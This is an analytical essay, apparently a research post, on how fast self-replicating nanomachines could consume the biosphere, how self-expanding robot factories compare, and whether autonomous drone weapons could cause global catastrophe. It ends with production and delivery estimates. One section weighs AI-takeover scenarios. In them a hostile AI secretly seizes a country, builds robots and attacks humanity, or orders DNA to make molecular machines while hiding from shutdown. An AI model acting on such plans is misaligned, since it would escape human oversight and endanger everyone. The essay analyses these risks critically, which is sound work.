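When the temperature is steady, the heat leaving equals the heat arriving. Freitas took the heat from sunlight to be 1.75 × 10^17 watts, which balances at 281 kelvins, or 8°C. If the temperature is to stay at or below 285 kelvins, four degrees higher, the machines can add at most

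2.8 × 10^7 × 285⁴ − 1.75 × 10^17 ≈ 1.0 × 10^16 watts

That is about 800 times the power humanity used in 1998, by the estimate in Freitas's textbook *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999). The book proposed a much lower limit of 10^15 watts for all the world's nanomachines, on the grounds that twice as much might melt the polar ice.

The model is crude because it leaves out the greenhouse effect and the sunlight that clouds and ice reflect, but its answer is about right. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) calculates that 7°C of warming would take about 1.2 × 10^16 watts. Scaled in proportion, 4°C would take about 7 × 10^15 watts. The limit also applies to civilisations. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) used similar reasoning to find that energy use growing by about 1% a year could make an Earth-like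 planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calculates when human energy use would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water.

The remaining number is the heat released in making each kilogram of machines. Freitas used 100 megajoules, Drexler's estimate for chemical processing not specially designed to save energy. With a replication time of 100 seconds, each kilogram of machines would give off a megawatt of heat. Ten million tonnes of machines, only two millionths of the biomass, would reach the ceiling of 10^16 watts. Beyond that size, the population could stay under the ceiling only by replicating more slowly as it grew.

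Freitas calculated how long the last doubling would take for several temperatures and several amounts of heat per kilogram. A selection of his results, converted from seconds, looks like this:

| Average temperature of the Earth | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C of warming) | 19 months | 8 weeks | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

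Drexler thought very refined machines might approach the theoretical minimum of 0.1 megajoules, but Freitas knew of no design that could. Water boils at 100°C, and wood and paper can catch fire at around 230°C, so hotter replicators would start to destroy their own food.

### Checking the 20 months

The famous 20 months is the top left entry in the table below, rounded up. It comes from dividing 5 × 10^23 joules, or 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter on Earth, by 10^16 watts. But the calculation is supposed to cover only the last doubling, when half of the biomass is already gone. The 100 megajoules is also Drexler's estimate for each kilogram of finished product, and more than three quarters of the biomass would end up as waste. The second and third rows correct for both problems. They are calculated from Freitas's inputs but do not appear in his paper.

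| What the 100 MJ/kg applies to | Mass | Heat | Time at 4°C of warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All living matter | 5 × 10^15 kg | 5 × 10^23 J | 19 months |
| The half eaten in the last doubling | 2.5 × 10^15 kg | 2.5 × 10^23 J | 9.5 months |
| New machines made in the last doubling | 6 × 10^14 kg | 6 × 10^22 J | 2.3 months |

The third row fits Drexler's estimate. It covers only the last doubling, and the earlier doublings under the ceiling together take about as long. Freitas doubled the time for this reason in another example, in which the Earth warms to 27°C and the process takes about seven months, but he did not double the 20 months. Doubling the time here too would give more than three years on his accounting and about four and a half months on the corrected one.

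The total energy available gives a similar answer. Freitas put the energy stored in all living matter at about 10^23 joules, a fifth of the heat that his 20 months requires. Replicators that lived only on biomass could release no more than this stored energy, and at 10^16 watts they would use it up in a little under four months. This bound is more robust than the others because it doesn't depend on the 100 megajoules. Very wasteful replicators would burn more of the biomass and leave fewer copies, but at the same power they would run out just as soon.

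Even the 4°C figure is less reliable than it looks, because the equation assumes that the planet's temperature has settled, and oceans take years to warm. Freitas calculated that the energy in all living matter would warm the oceans and the ground by about 0.01°C if it spread evenly through them, and would heat the biomass itself by about 5,000°C if it stayed there. The actual result would fall somewhere between the two, with forests burning while the global average temperature hardly changed. Air also conducts heat poorly. Freitas estimated that if the process took six months, the temperature could differ by 4°C across a still layer of air one centimetre thick above the machines, enough for satellites to detect.

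### Finney's objections

Hal Finney, a cryptography programmer, criticised the paper within weeks on a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had lacked them, but disputed what they meant.

Finney first objected to the 4°C limit on warming. The process takes 20 months only if the replicators multiply slowly enough to avoid detection, and he thought it absurd that they could eat the biosphere without anyone noticing. He imagined people losing New York and concluding that nothing was wrong because the global temperature had risen by only four degrees. There is no reason to expect replicators to slow down at that point unless someone designed them for stealth. Another message in the discussion, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), pointed out that with Freitas's replication time, the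 replicators would go from producing enough heat for 4°C of warming to enough for 100°C in about ten minutes.

A serious problem with the heat limit is that it restricts only how much living matter can become machines, not how much can die. If replicators overheat and burn a forest, they destroy it even though they fail to reproduce efficiently.

Robert Bradbury, who had prepared the web version of the paper, defended it by saying that it was only meant to set limits (Bradbury 2000). He agreed that people would notice long before the end, and expected machines that turned living matter into something else to show up early through local heat and changes in the light reflected from the ground. That seems right, but it concerns detection, and Finney had complained that the paper treated detection as the hard part and defence as comparatively easy.

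Finney's second objection was to the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler had offered it for systems in which saving energy was not a priority, whereas a stealthy replicator would need to save as much as possible. Finney noted that at 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven-month example falls to about three weeks. With the corrected accounting, the 4°C case falls from four and a half months to two weeks.

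He added that even plants do better than 100, since Freitas gave them a figure of 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. *Nanomedicine* gives this figure as the energy needed to turn carbon dioxide into plant matter, and most of that energy stays in the plant as food for whatever eats it. The figure doesn't measure waste heat, so the comparison is weak evidence of how hot a replicator would run.

Bradbury's better reply was that efficiency takes time. Fast-moving parts waste energy, and he knew of no evidence that a machine could be both efficient and quick. But a replicator doesn't need to copy itself quickly. Suppose, as a simplification, that the heat released per kilogram falls in proportion to copying speed. A machine that took 1,000 seconds to copy itself instead of 100 would release 10 megajoules per kilogram instead of 100. Its unobstructed growth would take 21 hours instead of two,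 but its time at the ceiling would drop from four and a half months to two weeks, so it would finish about four months earlier.

McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, observed that replicators could also get around the heat limit by doing most of their damage without turning everything into replicators. They might convert 10% of the living matter around them and keep the other 90% in pieces, in a sort of stomach. This would release much less heat and let them spread about ten times faster than Freitas estimated. McCluskey also wanted to know the least energy needed to kill a kilogram of living matter. Nobody has published a figure, but it could be tiny, since a replicator, like a venomous snake, might not have to digest an animal to kill it.

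The only firm part of the heat limit is the power that the Earth can radiate at a given temperature, which no replicator design would change. The figures for heat per kilogram and replication time describe machines that nobody has designed in detail, and the assumption that the machines would convert everything they killed, while keeping the planet cool, is a guess about what their builders would want. Freitas's paper gives good reasons to think that total conversion in two hours is impossible, but it doesn't establish that the world would have 20 months.

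Later writers have mostly repeated Freitas's estimates instead of recalculating them. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley-James, 2015), a study of how astronomers might detect dead civilisations, cites him for the claim that replicators could convert about a quarter of the Earth's biomass in as little as "a few weeks". The quarter is his figure for the carbon fraction of biomass, but the study offers no new calculation of the time.

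### Replicators in the sea, on rock and in the air

Freitas also considered replicators that would first multiply on something other than living things. In one version, which he called "grey plankton", they would grow on the seabed, using methane trapped there and carbon dioxide dissolved in the water, and then come ashore in huge numbers. These two sources hold dozens of times more carbon than all living things do. But combining the two gases releases only about 0.5 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, and Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machine would take 100 megajoules, so the replicators would probably have to bring oxygen down from the surface.

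Freitas expected the replicators' heat to reveal them early, but his estimate treats the sea as perfectly still, and real seawater moves and mixes. With a replication time of 1,000 seconds, about 20,000 tonnes of them worldwide would release 0.005 watts per square metre of seabed, which he thought would create a measurable difference of 1°C across the bottom 100 metres of water. Elsewhere in the paper, he gives the natural heat flow from the Earth's interior as 0.05 watts per square metre, ten times as much. By the same formula, that heat should already produce a difference of 10°C across every 100 metres of deep water, but it doesn't. Temperature measurements could therefore miss a far larger population than he estimated.

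"Grey lichen" would live on bare rock and build itself from silicon, aluminium, iron, titanium and oxygen. Rock has plenty of those elements but almost no usable energy, so the machines would depend on sunlight. If they covered all the land and captured 30% of strong sunlight for eight hours a day, they would collect 6 × 10^15 watts. That is enough to make 60,000 tonnes of new machines per second if each kilogram takes 100 megajoules to build. At that rate they would match the weight of all living things in about 2.6 years, after consuming the top centimetre of the continents. The waste-heat ceiling would hardly apply, because most of that sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. If each kilogram took only 10 megajoules to build, the 2.6 years would fall to about three months.

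The most alarming version is "grey dust", which would float in the air, run on sunlight and build copies of itself from carbon dioxide, water vapour, nitrogen and oxygen. It could kill plants by blocking their light, without needing to consume anything alive.

Airborne machines would collect gas and light through their surfaces. Smaller machines have more surface for their weight, so they could replicate faster, with replication time proportional to radius. Because carbon dioxide is scarce, a machine with a radius of one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) could copy itself only about once every three and a half hours. Ultraviolet light limits how small the machines can be because it breaks chemical bonds. Freitas assumed that one broken bond would disable a machine, and calculated that it would need a graphite shield 215 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre).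 With the shield, the smallest machine that could make enough copies of itself has a radius of 275 nanometres and a replication time of about 46 minutes.

It is easy to work out when such machines would darken the sky. Each casts a shadow of area πr², where *r* is its radius, so the number needed to shade a fraction *f* of the Earth's surface is 4πR²*f* divided by πr². Growing to that number from one machine takes

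t = τ ln(4fR²/r²)

The machines would block all sunlight (*f* = 1) after 2.0 days, when they number about 2 × 10^27. They would block 1% of it (*f* = 0.01) after 1.85 days. Freitas thought that instruments of the time could detect a 1% change, which would leave τ ln 100, or about 3.5 hours, between detection and darkness.

More sensitive instruments would help little. A detector a million times as sensitive could find the dust when it blocked one part in a hundred million of the sunlight, but that would give only 14 hours' warning. When the sky went dark, the machines would weigh only about 370 million tonnes in total. Spread through the whole atmosphere, they would amount to 0.085 milligrams per cubic metre, not much more than the dust Freitas reported for the air of a typical industrial city.

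Because shadows overlap, machines scattered at random with a total shadow equal to the Earth's surface would block about 63% of direct sunlight, not all of it as this calculation assumes. By then they would also be competing for light and no longer growing exponentially, but even at a steady pace they could block 99% within another three hours.

The more important correction is that Freitas set aside the time needed for dispersal. He estimated that machines from a single site would take weeks to drift round the world, so a single machine could not darken the whole Earth in two days. Unless somebody released the dust from a great many places, the darkness would begin over one region and spread with the wind. Distant countries would then have much more warning, but people in the first region would not.

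Other assumptions may understate the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), in the same mailing-list discussion, pointed out that assuming one radiation strike disables a machine is cautious when arguing that nanomachines are possible, but reckless when estimating the worst they could do. He would have tried the calculation with 1,000 or 10,000 strikes. A tougher machine needs less shielding, so it can be smaller. With a radius of 100 nanometres, it would copy itself in roughly 1,000 seconds, and the two days would shrink to about 18 hours, with 77 minutes between 1% and full shade.

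Freitas proposed catching the dust with a net carried by defensive machines. In a follow-up message, Finney called the idea unpromising and wrote that "we better hope that it's not possible to build CHON replicators", meaning machines made only of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. He doubted that it was possible, since most large designs also used other elements. Freitas compared three designs, none of them a replicator. A device for controlling fine movements was 91% CHON by weight, but a pump and a gear were each less than 40%. Most of the rest was silicon, which the air contains only as traces of dust. A machine that needed even a few per cent of silicon or sulphur could not multiply quickly in clean air.

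## What an autonomous army shares with grey goo

An autonomous army could not multiply in clean air or in a forest either, because its weapons would come from factories. But like grey goo, it could grow without human workers. Today, weapons factories need workers, as do the mines and power stations that supply them, so a country's workforce limits how many weapons it can make. Robots that could do all those jobs would remove that limit. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that a country with few people and automated industry could then field far more firepower than a much more populous country without it. He adds that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that a government that needed them for neither role could more easily ignore them.

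Neither grey goo nor an autonomous army would need a person to approve each act of destruction. Both could also overwhelm a defence by numbers, since a battery with 100 interceptors can't stop 200 drones, however accurate it is. But an army would need factories to replace its lost drones, whereas a few surviving replicators could rebuild the whole population from the material around them.

Grey goo and an autonomous army might both be hard to stop once released. Goo might have no receiver for a stop signal and no owner who wanted to send one. An army's owner would normally want to be able to stop it, but jamming or a fault could prevent that.

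The main difference is what sustains them. Goo feeds on its surroundings, so an opponent could starve it only by removing the living matter in its path. An army depends on mines, power stations, factories and transport, most of which are large, fixed and possible to bomb. Unlike goo, which has no target, an army also has a purpose, or at least its owner does. If the owner wants territory or obedience, an opponent can negotiate, threaten retaliation or surrender, options that don't exist against goo.

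People also have a reason to build an autonomous army, because it serves a purpose. Grey goo, by contrast, has "essentially no military and no commercial value", according to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research and advocacy group that Freitas and Merkle quote at length. The group's research director was Chris Phoenix, Drexler's co-author.

### When it helps a weapon to copy itself

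Phoenix and Drexler thought that weapons that do not copy themselves would serve armies better than replicators. They expected these weapons to attract more investment, which would make them the greater danger and a matter for arms control.

Such weapons would also be more efficient than a free-living replicator, which has to carry equipment for digesting raw material and building copies of itself. During an attack, that equipment only adds weight.

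Whether the weight is worth carrying depends on time. Suppose that the equipment for reproduction weighs *k* times as much as the rest of the weapon. For the same total mass, an army could have 1 + *k* times as many ordinary weapons. A replicating force with replication time *T* catches up after

t = T log₂(1 + k)

If *k* is 9, the replicating force needs about 3.3 replication times. At Drexler's replication time of 1,000 seconds, that is 55 minutes, so the ordinary weapons lose their advantage almost at once. At a replication time of one year, it is more than three years, and the war may be over by then. The formula also favors the replicators, because it assumes that they have unlimited materials on the spot and that the other side gets no new deliveries. Phoenix and Drexler were therefore right about any weapon that reproduces slowly. Against a very fast replicator that worked outdoors,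 they would have to base their case on control instead of efficiency.

Carrying the means of reproduction also helps when an attacker can get only a tiny amount to the target, or when the equipment weighs almost nothing. A contagious germ can start from a small release and multiply inside its victims. A computer worm is the clearest example of weightless equipment, since it is only a copy of a program and runs on machines the victim has already paid for. But germs and worms are hard to aim and can come back to the country that released them, which is a serious defect in a weapon. The Center thought goo might appeal to blackmailers, or to irresponsible hobbyists like those who release computer viruses.

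The distinction matters for how an army could cause a global catastrophe. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. In an online discussion, he said his intuition was that, at least in the medium term, autonomous weapons would create this risk "primarily through escalation to nuclear war" unless they were self-replicating. That makes sense, because a fixed stock of weapons can do only limited damage unless it sets off something worse. Aguirre asked for other scenarios, and one candidate is an army of ordinary weapons made by factories that build more factories.

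### Moving reproduction into the factory

If factories build the drones, the drones don't have to carry manufacturing equipment. The factories can also help build more factories, so production can grow exponentially while each weapon stays light. No single machine has to be able to make all its own parts, as long as the system as a whole can, a property called closure.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) worked through this problem for a self-copying Moon factory from a NASA summer study. They divided closure into matter, energy and information. The system must be able to make every part, power the work, and direct it. It must also make enough of each part, fast enough.

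Parts are difficult because each one may need tools that contain new kinds of part, which need further tools. Suppose that a factory has 1,000 kinds of part, and that making each kind requires, on average, *r* new kinds. The total is

1,000 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − r)

With *r* at 0.5, the factory ends up with 2,000 kinds of part, and with *r* at 0.9 it has 10,000. If *r* is 1 or more, the list of parts never ends, so closure is impossible.

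Designers can avoid much of this by importing the hardest items, such as microchips and precision bearings. Freitas and Zachary cite studies that put closure at 90–96% for some space factories and call the remainder "vitamin parts". *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) explains that nearly full closure is far easier than full closure because making chips requires heavy, advanced equipment. The factory in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) doubles its mass, energy supply and machine production, but imports its most complicated machinery from Earth.

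The imports grow as fast as the factory does. If a 100-tonne factory doubles every year and imports 4% of what it adds, it needs 4 tonnes in the first year and about 2,000 tonnes in the tenth. Those shipments would be a weak point for an army. A country that builds its own drones but buys the chips depends on whoever sells them.

Freitas and Zachary point out that Earth's industries together already make all their own machines, though they use billions of people to do it. If robots replaced those people, the economy would be a free-living replicator, since it would mine its own ore and collect its own energy, but no individual robot would be one. Freitas and Zachary did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be, but one that includes mines and chip plants would be much easier to find than a bacterium.

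### What self-assembling robots have done

Laboratory robots are far from closure. *Kinematic* machines that assemble copies from ready-made parts go back to Penrose's wooden blocks, which hooked together when someone shook them. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* describes such assembly as the simplest form of self-replication and only one part of full self-construction.

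*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), from Hod Lipson's laboratory at Columbia University, describes battery-powered bars, each 28 centimetres long, that lengthen, shorten and join at the ends with magnets. Six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which combined into a flat shape. This shape crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron, which then picked up a seventh bar as a walking stick and moved over 66.5% faster down a slope. People controlled the bars in all the physical experiments, on a course with a ledge and an obstacle placed where the robots needed them.

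The second experiment came closer to reproduction. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a robot from five identical modules, each with a battery, a small computer, motors and magnets. It collected five loose modules one at a time, folded them into a robot like itself and separated from it. The new robot could move. A three-module robot did the same. But a person steered both parents, each design succeeded in a single demonstration, and nobody has yet tested whether the offspring can produce a third robot.

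These robots cannot make any of their modules, so they can multiply only while people supply the modules. They also lack closure of information, because a person makes the decisions.

Other groups have designed robots that build on a lattice. In *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, a robot's gripper can directly handle only three types of component. *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025) describes a construction robot that moves like an inchworm. The goal, not yet achieved, is for modules to solder themselves together so that one robot can assemble more. Such work could make factories more flexible, but an army would gain little from robots that assemble other robots if people still had to make the motors, batteries and chips.

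### How fast automated industry could double

Binder's series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), gives the most detailed estimates of factory growth. He assumes that AI can do any job a person can, with robots doing the physical work, and that technology otherwise stays as it is.

Binder starts with US government tables showing what about 400 industries buy from each other. He adds figures for the equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. Then he looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest together if they reinvest everything. Von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine, also worked out how to calculate this maximum rate. If that rate is *g* per year, the doubling time is ln 2 / *g*.

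The table gives the results in months. Each row keeps the costs in the rows above it.

| Cost added to the calculation | Plants run day and night, with normal stoppages | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing to replace workers | 11 | 7 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 14 | 9 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 26 | 15 |

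The robots themselves hardly slow growth, because a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker and works around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. Machinery and buildings slow growth more, because the economy needs so much of both.

Delays matter more the faster an economy grows. In a simplified version with one industry, where new capital takes *L* years to start work and the growth rate without delays would be *a*, the actual rate satisfies

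g = a e^(−gL)

If *a* is 0.8 per year, a six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from 10 months to 14, and a two-year delay lengthens it to 22.

Production methods could also change. In the third post of the series, Binder assumes production without offices and other things that only human workers need, with cheaper and shorter-lived equipment, and with older methods that used more labour and less machinery. These changes lower his central estimate to between four and eight months.

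These rates apply to an economy that has already reorganized around building machines. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow this fast. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also expect a gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. They compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots at the time to that of "an extremely drunk person".

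The most serious of several objections that readers raised to the first post concerns chips. One reader doubted that the world could double its production of advanced chips every year, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to arrive. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital involved, but conceded that he had not studied the question in detail. Even if their share by value is small, a shortage of chips could still hold back the rest of the economy. This objection is particularly strong for autonomous weapons, which cannot work without chips.

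Another reader asked who would buy all the output. That question applies better to cars than to weapons. Someone in the discussion replied that countries could have an arms race, and that there is no limit to how much one can cost.

Energy could be a tighter limit. Binder found in the fourth post that, with current technology, energy production limits growth more than any other sector. He had earlier calculated that switching entirely to solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 18, not counting construction delays. A reader said four hours of storage was far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. Power plants are large and hard to hide, so the sector that most limits an automated army's growth would be one of the easiest to attack.

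Binder responds to doubts about full automation by arguing that a few remaining human tasks would not stop growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes the released workers can do the remaining jobs, which is doubtful if those jobs are in chip plants.

Binder's analysis shows that rapid industrial growth is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is, according to a fair criticism in an introduction to a repost of Moorhouse's podcast interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). The tables are good evidence that equipment could reproduce itself in a year or two if labour were no obstacle, but they can't show when AI and robots will be able to do the labour. Binder wrote in August 2026 that existing systems were not close to being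 able to.

### A replicator and a factory compared

Suppose one replicator weighs 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, the figure used earlier for a machine with a billion atoms, and copies itself every 1,000 seconds. Suppose also that a 100-tonne factory doubles every year, the size and speed that Freitas and Zachary chose for their lunar design. If both have everything they need, the time each takes to grow from a mass *m* to a mass *M* is T log₂(M/m), where T is its doubling time.

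| Total mass | Replicators | Factory system |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 20 hours | at the start |
| 1 million tonnes | 24 hours | 13 years |
| 1 billion tonnes | 26 hours | 23 years |
| 5 trillion tonnes, as much as all living things | 30 hours | 36 years |

The factory starts with 5 × 10^21 times as much mass as the replicators, but they catch up in less than a day. After that, they gain more mass each hour than the factory does in three years.

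Size explains part of the gap. An engineer who commented on Binder's third post estimated that most industrial processes run *N* times faster when everything is *N* times smaller. He calculated that a machine shop at a fifth of normal size could double its equipment in about five weeks. A microscopic replicator would double much faster still, if it can work at all. The replicators' column also leaves out heat, distance and scarce ingredients, which would slow them long before the last row.

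The starting point matters much more when growth is slow. A country that begins with 1,000 times as much industry as its rival is ten years ahead if both double their industry every year. The same advantage would put one group of replicators less than three hours ahead of another. Likewise, destroying 99.9% of the factories would set a country's industry back ten years, while destroying 99.9% of the replicators would delay them by less than three hours.

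The owner of the factory must also decide when to stop expanding it and start making weapons. Suppose the factory makes its own weight in goods each year. If it spends nine years making more factories and the tenth making only weapons, it produces 51,200 tonnes of them. If it puts half of its output into weapons from the beginning, it makes about 5,700 tonnes over the same ten years. Waiting gives the owner nine times as many weapons but leaves the factories with nothing to protect them for nine years. Much of the build-up would also look like ordinary industrial investment. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, so a rival that waited for weapons to appear might already be too late to catch up.

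### Robots or molecular machines in an AI takeover

The same choice between factories and replicators comes up in arguments about whether AI could destroy humanity. An AI system that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity unless something else could run the power stations and replace broken equipment. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum essay, concludes that a hostile AI would need machines able to maintain themselves without people if it meant to outlive humanity. It could still kill people without such machines, but it would destroy itself too.

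The essay describes a scenario in which an AI secretly takes control of one country, uses robots to build more robots, and attacks everyone else with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones. The scenario doesn't require molecular manufacturing or an AI vastly more intelligent than people, two assumptions that many readers find improbable.

But there would have to be many robots. According to the essay, their industry would grow until it was comparable in size to the world economy, perhaps in about a year, and the main difficulty would be chip plants. Binder's figures make a year look far too short. A country with 5% of the world's output would need more than four doublings to match the whole. That would take over four years at one doubling a year, or about 17 months at one every four months, and the slow period of conversion would come first. The essay acknowledges that such an industry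 could be difficult to hide, and other countries would have years to notice and attack it.

On the opposing view, which the essay associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, this visibility would lead a capable AI to choose molecular machines. It could order DNA from commercial laboratories, use it to make proteins that assemble the first machines, and let those machines multiply. In the essay's scenario, making the DNA takes a few weeks and the first replication takes a few days. The AI could stay hidden until it was ready, and it would no longer depend on power grids or data centres that people could shut down.

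Molecular machines would be the quicker route if the AI already had a working design. But the few weeks cover only manufacture, not the work of finding the design and correcting it when the first attempts fail. Laboratories have failed to assemble even a bacterium from its working parts, which suggests that this work could be the longest stage. A very capable AI might shorten it greatly, but nobody knows by how much. Engineers already know how to make robots, although robots would multiply more slowly.

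A commenter on the forum post *The Industrial Explosion* imagines an AI using fast-breeding organisms to produce larger "biorobots", which would then build ordinary mines and factories. The commenter points out that fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days and don't depend on worldwide supply chains. Nobody has made anything like these biorobots.

The routes would call for different precautions. Controls on DNA synthesis would make it harder for an AI to obtain its first molecular machines, but would do nothing to stop a robot factory. An air strike or a power cut could stop the factory, but might be too late to stop molecular machines that had already spread beyond the laboratory.

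## Could autonomous weapons kill on a catastrophic scale?

Whoever owns the factories, a stock of autonomous weapons can cause a global catastrophe only if it can kill enough people. The argument that it could has four premises:

1. Somebody can make enough of the weapons.
2. The weapons can get to where people are.
3. Once there, they can find people and kill them.
4. Somebody would order such an attack, or would lose control of weapons able to carry it out.

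How many weapons it would take depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, set the threshold at one million deaths, spread over several regions of the world, within a few years at most. They chose a figure between the two markers in an earlier definition, which treated 10,000 deaths as too few and 10 million as enough. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, which is low for a term that usually means harm to a large part of humanity. An attack that killed 100,000 people in one city would not be a global catastrophe by either their threshold or the usual meaning.

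### Making enough of them

*Slaughterbots*, a 2017 Future of Life Institute film in which tiny drones hunt people down, gave small autonomous killer drones their nickname. Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* started with the most extreme case, a drone for every person on Earth. Turchin rounded the world's population up to 10 billion and assumed that each drone destroys itself and kills exactly one person. Small camera drones cost about $30 at the time, so 10 billion of them would cost $300 billion. He thought even a superpower could not do this, and the figure leaves out delivery and drones that fail.

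He then took $100 billion as the most a superpower would spend on such a weapon, which allows $10 per drone. Using a calculator for mass production, he estimated that making 1,000 times as many drones would cut the price of each to a seventh, a fall of about 18% every time output doubles. On that basis a drone might cost $1.30, and a superpower could afford tens of billions of them.

The weak point in Turchin's argument is the $30 drone he started with. It flies for about ten minutes and covers a kilometre or two, while his own conditions for a global risk include a range of more than 1,000 kilometres, perhaps with the help of larger carrier drones. Mass production makes a drone cheaper but doesn't extend its range. The market was also smaller than he expected. He extrapolated from a projection of 67 million consumer drones sold in 2021, but Maas and colleagues put actual sales in 2020 at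 around 5 million.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on an arithmetic error when they write that one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, so somebody might be able to build them quickly and secretly. Their footnote gives the volume of a drone the size of a large beetle, 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres, as 16 cubic centimetres, but it is 32. Ten billion drones would therefore fill 320,000 cubic metres rather than 160,000, and the hangar holds about 250,000. Even if packed solid, drones for the 8.3 billion people now alive would take up about 266,000 cubic metres, slightly more than the hangar holds.

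The slip hardly matters, because a second hangar would fix it. The larger problem is that storage space is almost no guide to how hard the drones would be to make. People buy roughly a billion smartphones a year. An industry three times that size would need about three years to make ten billion drones, and it would be much harder to hide than a hangar. MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing about a future in which AI has sped up technology and automated factories can multiply. Those conditions would make production easier, but they are a large assumption to leave out when repeating the claim.

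Production is a much smaller obstacle to killing a million people. Maas and colleagues, however, expected that procuring enough autonomous weapons for a global catastrophe would be difficult for a decade or so after they wrote. They based this on a 2019 forecast by Jane's, a defence information company, that buyers worldwide would acquire about 80,000 military surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. They also allowed that a state expecting to fight an equally powerful opponent might raise production quickly.

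In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million, as Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. A month earlier, Kostenko (2026) reported in *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість* that he had promised about 10 million by the end of the year, so the figure is a rate or a plan, not a completed count. At that rate, Ukraine makes as many drones every three days as Jane's expected the world's armed forces to buy in ten years. The comparison is a little unfair, since the forecast probably concerned larger aircraft, while Ukraine's total includes many of the small, cheap drones that the argument is about.

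### How autonomous the drones are

Zelensky's figure includes both drones that people steer and any that choose their own targets. *What happens when war gets automated?*, an article by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, calls slaughterbots "a regular feature of Ukraine's battlefields" and mentions early reports of a drone that locks onto soldiers' faces and fires. That is a strong claim to base on early reports. Maas and colleagues noted reports that drones capable in principle of full autonomy had appeared in the war in 2022, but found it difficult to tell whether any had operated autonomously. The same uncertainty applies to the Libyan case from 2020.

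Mission counts also don't measure autonomy. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) reported in November that Ukraine's ground robots had completed more than 30,000 missions in a record month. That shows how common the robots have become, but a person may drive a robot for its whole mission.

The best-established autonomous weapons are defensive. A 2017 survey found 49 weapon systems in service that could engage targets without an operator, according to Maas and colleagues, and dozens of navies have for years used automatic guns to shoot down missiles approaching their ships. Others are offensive, such as the swarm of small drones that Israel used in Gaza in May 2021 to locate, identify and strike targets. Nobody has shown that armed forces have millions of autonomous weapons.

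The United States is reorganising its forces to use more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command, to be led by a four-star officer, on 30 September 2026. The Pentagon needs legislation from Congress and hopes to formally establish the command on 1 October 2027. In the meantime, a team called Project Agincourt will try out its methods. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*, add that each armed service will set up its own component. The Express Tribune's *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) describes a shift from expensive conventional weapons towards cheaper ones that rely on AI.

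US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, set up its own autonomous warfare command in April, according to *US Southern Command stands up autonomous unit* (Stassis, 2026). Founders Pledge seems to have mistaken this smaller unit for the similarly named command for the whole American military that Hegseth announced five months later.

These plans support the first premise because they bring budgets, careers and steady orders for factories. They are weaker evidence for the other three, since an army can buy a million drones to destroy tanks without having the means or desire to use them against a city.

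### Reaching people and finding them

Delivery gets harder as the number of intended victims rises. Turchin calculated that a billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tonnes, which only large cargo ships could carry. Ten billion would weigh a million tonnes, and the attacker would have to spread them over every inhabited part of the world. An attack on one city would avoid almost all of these difficulties.

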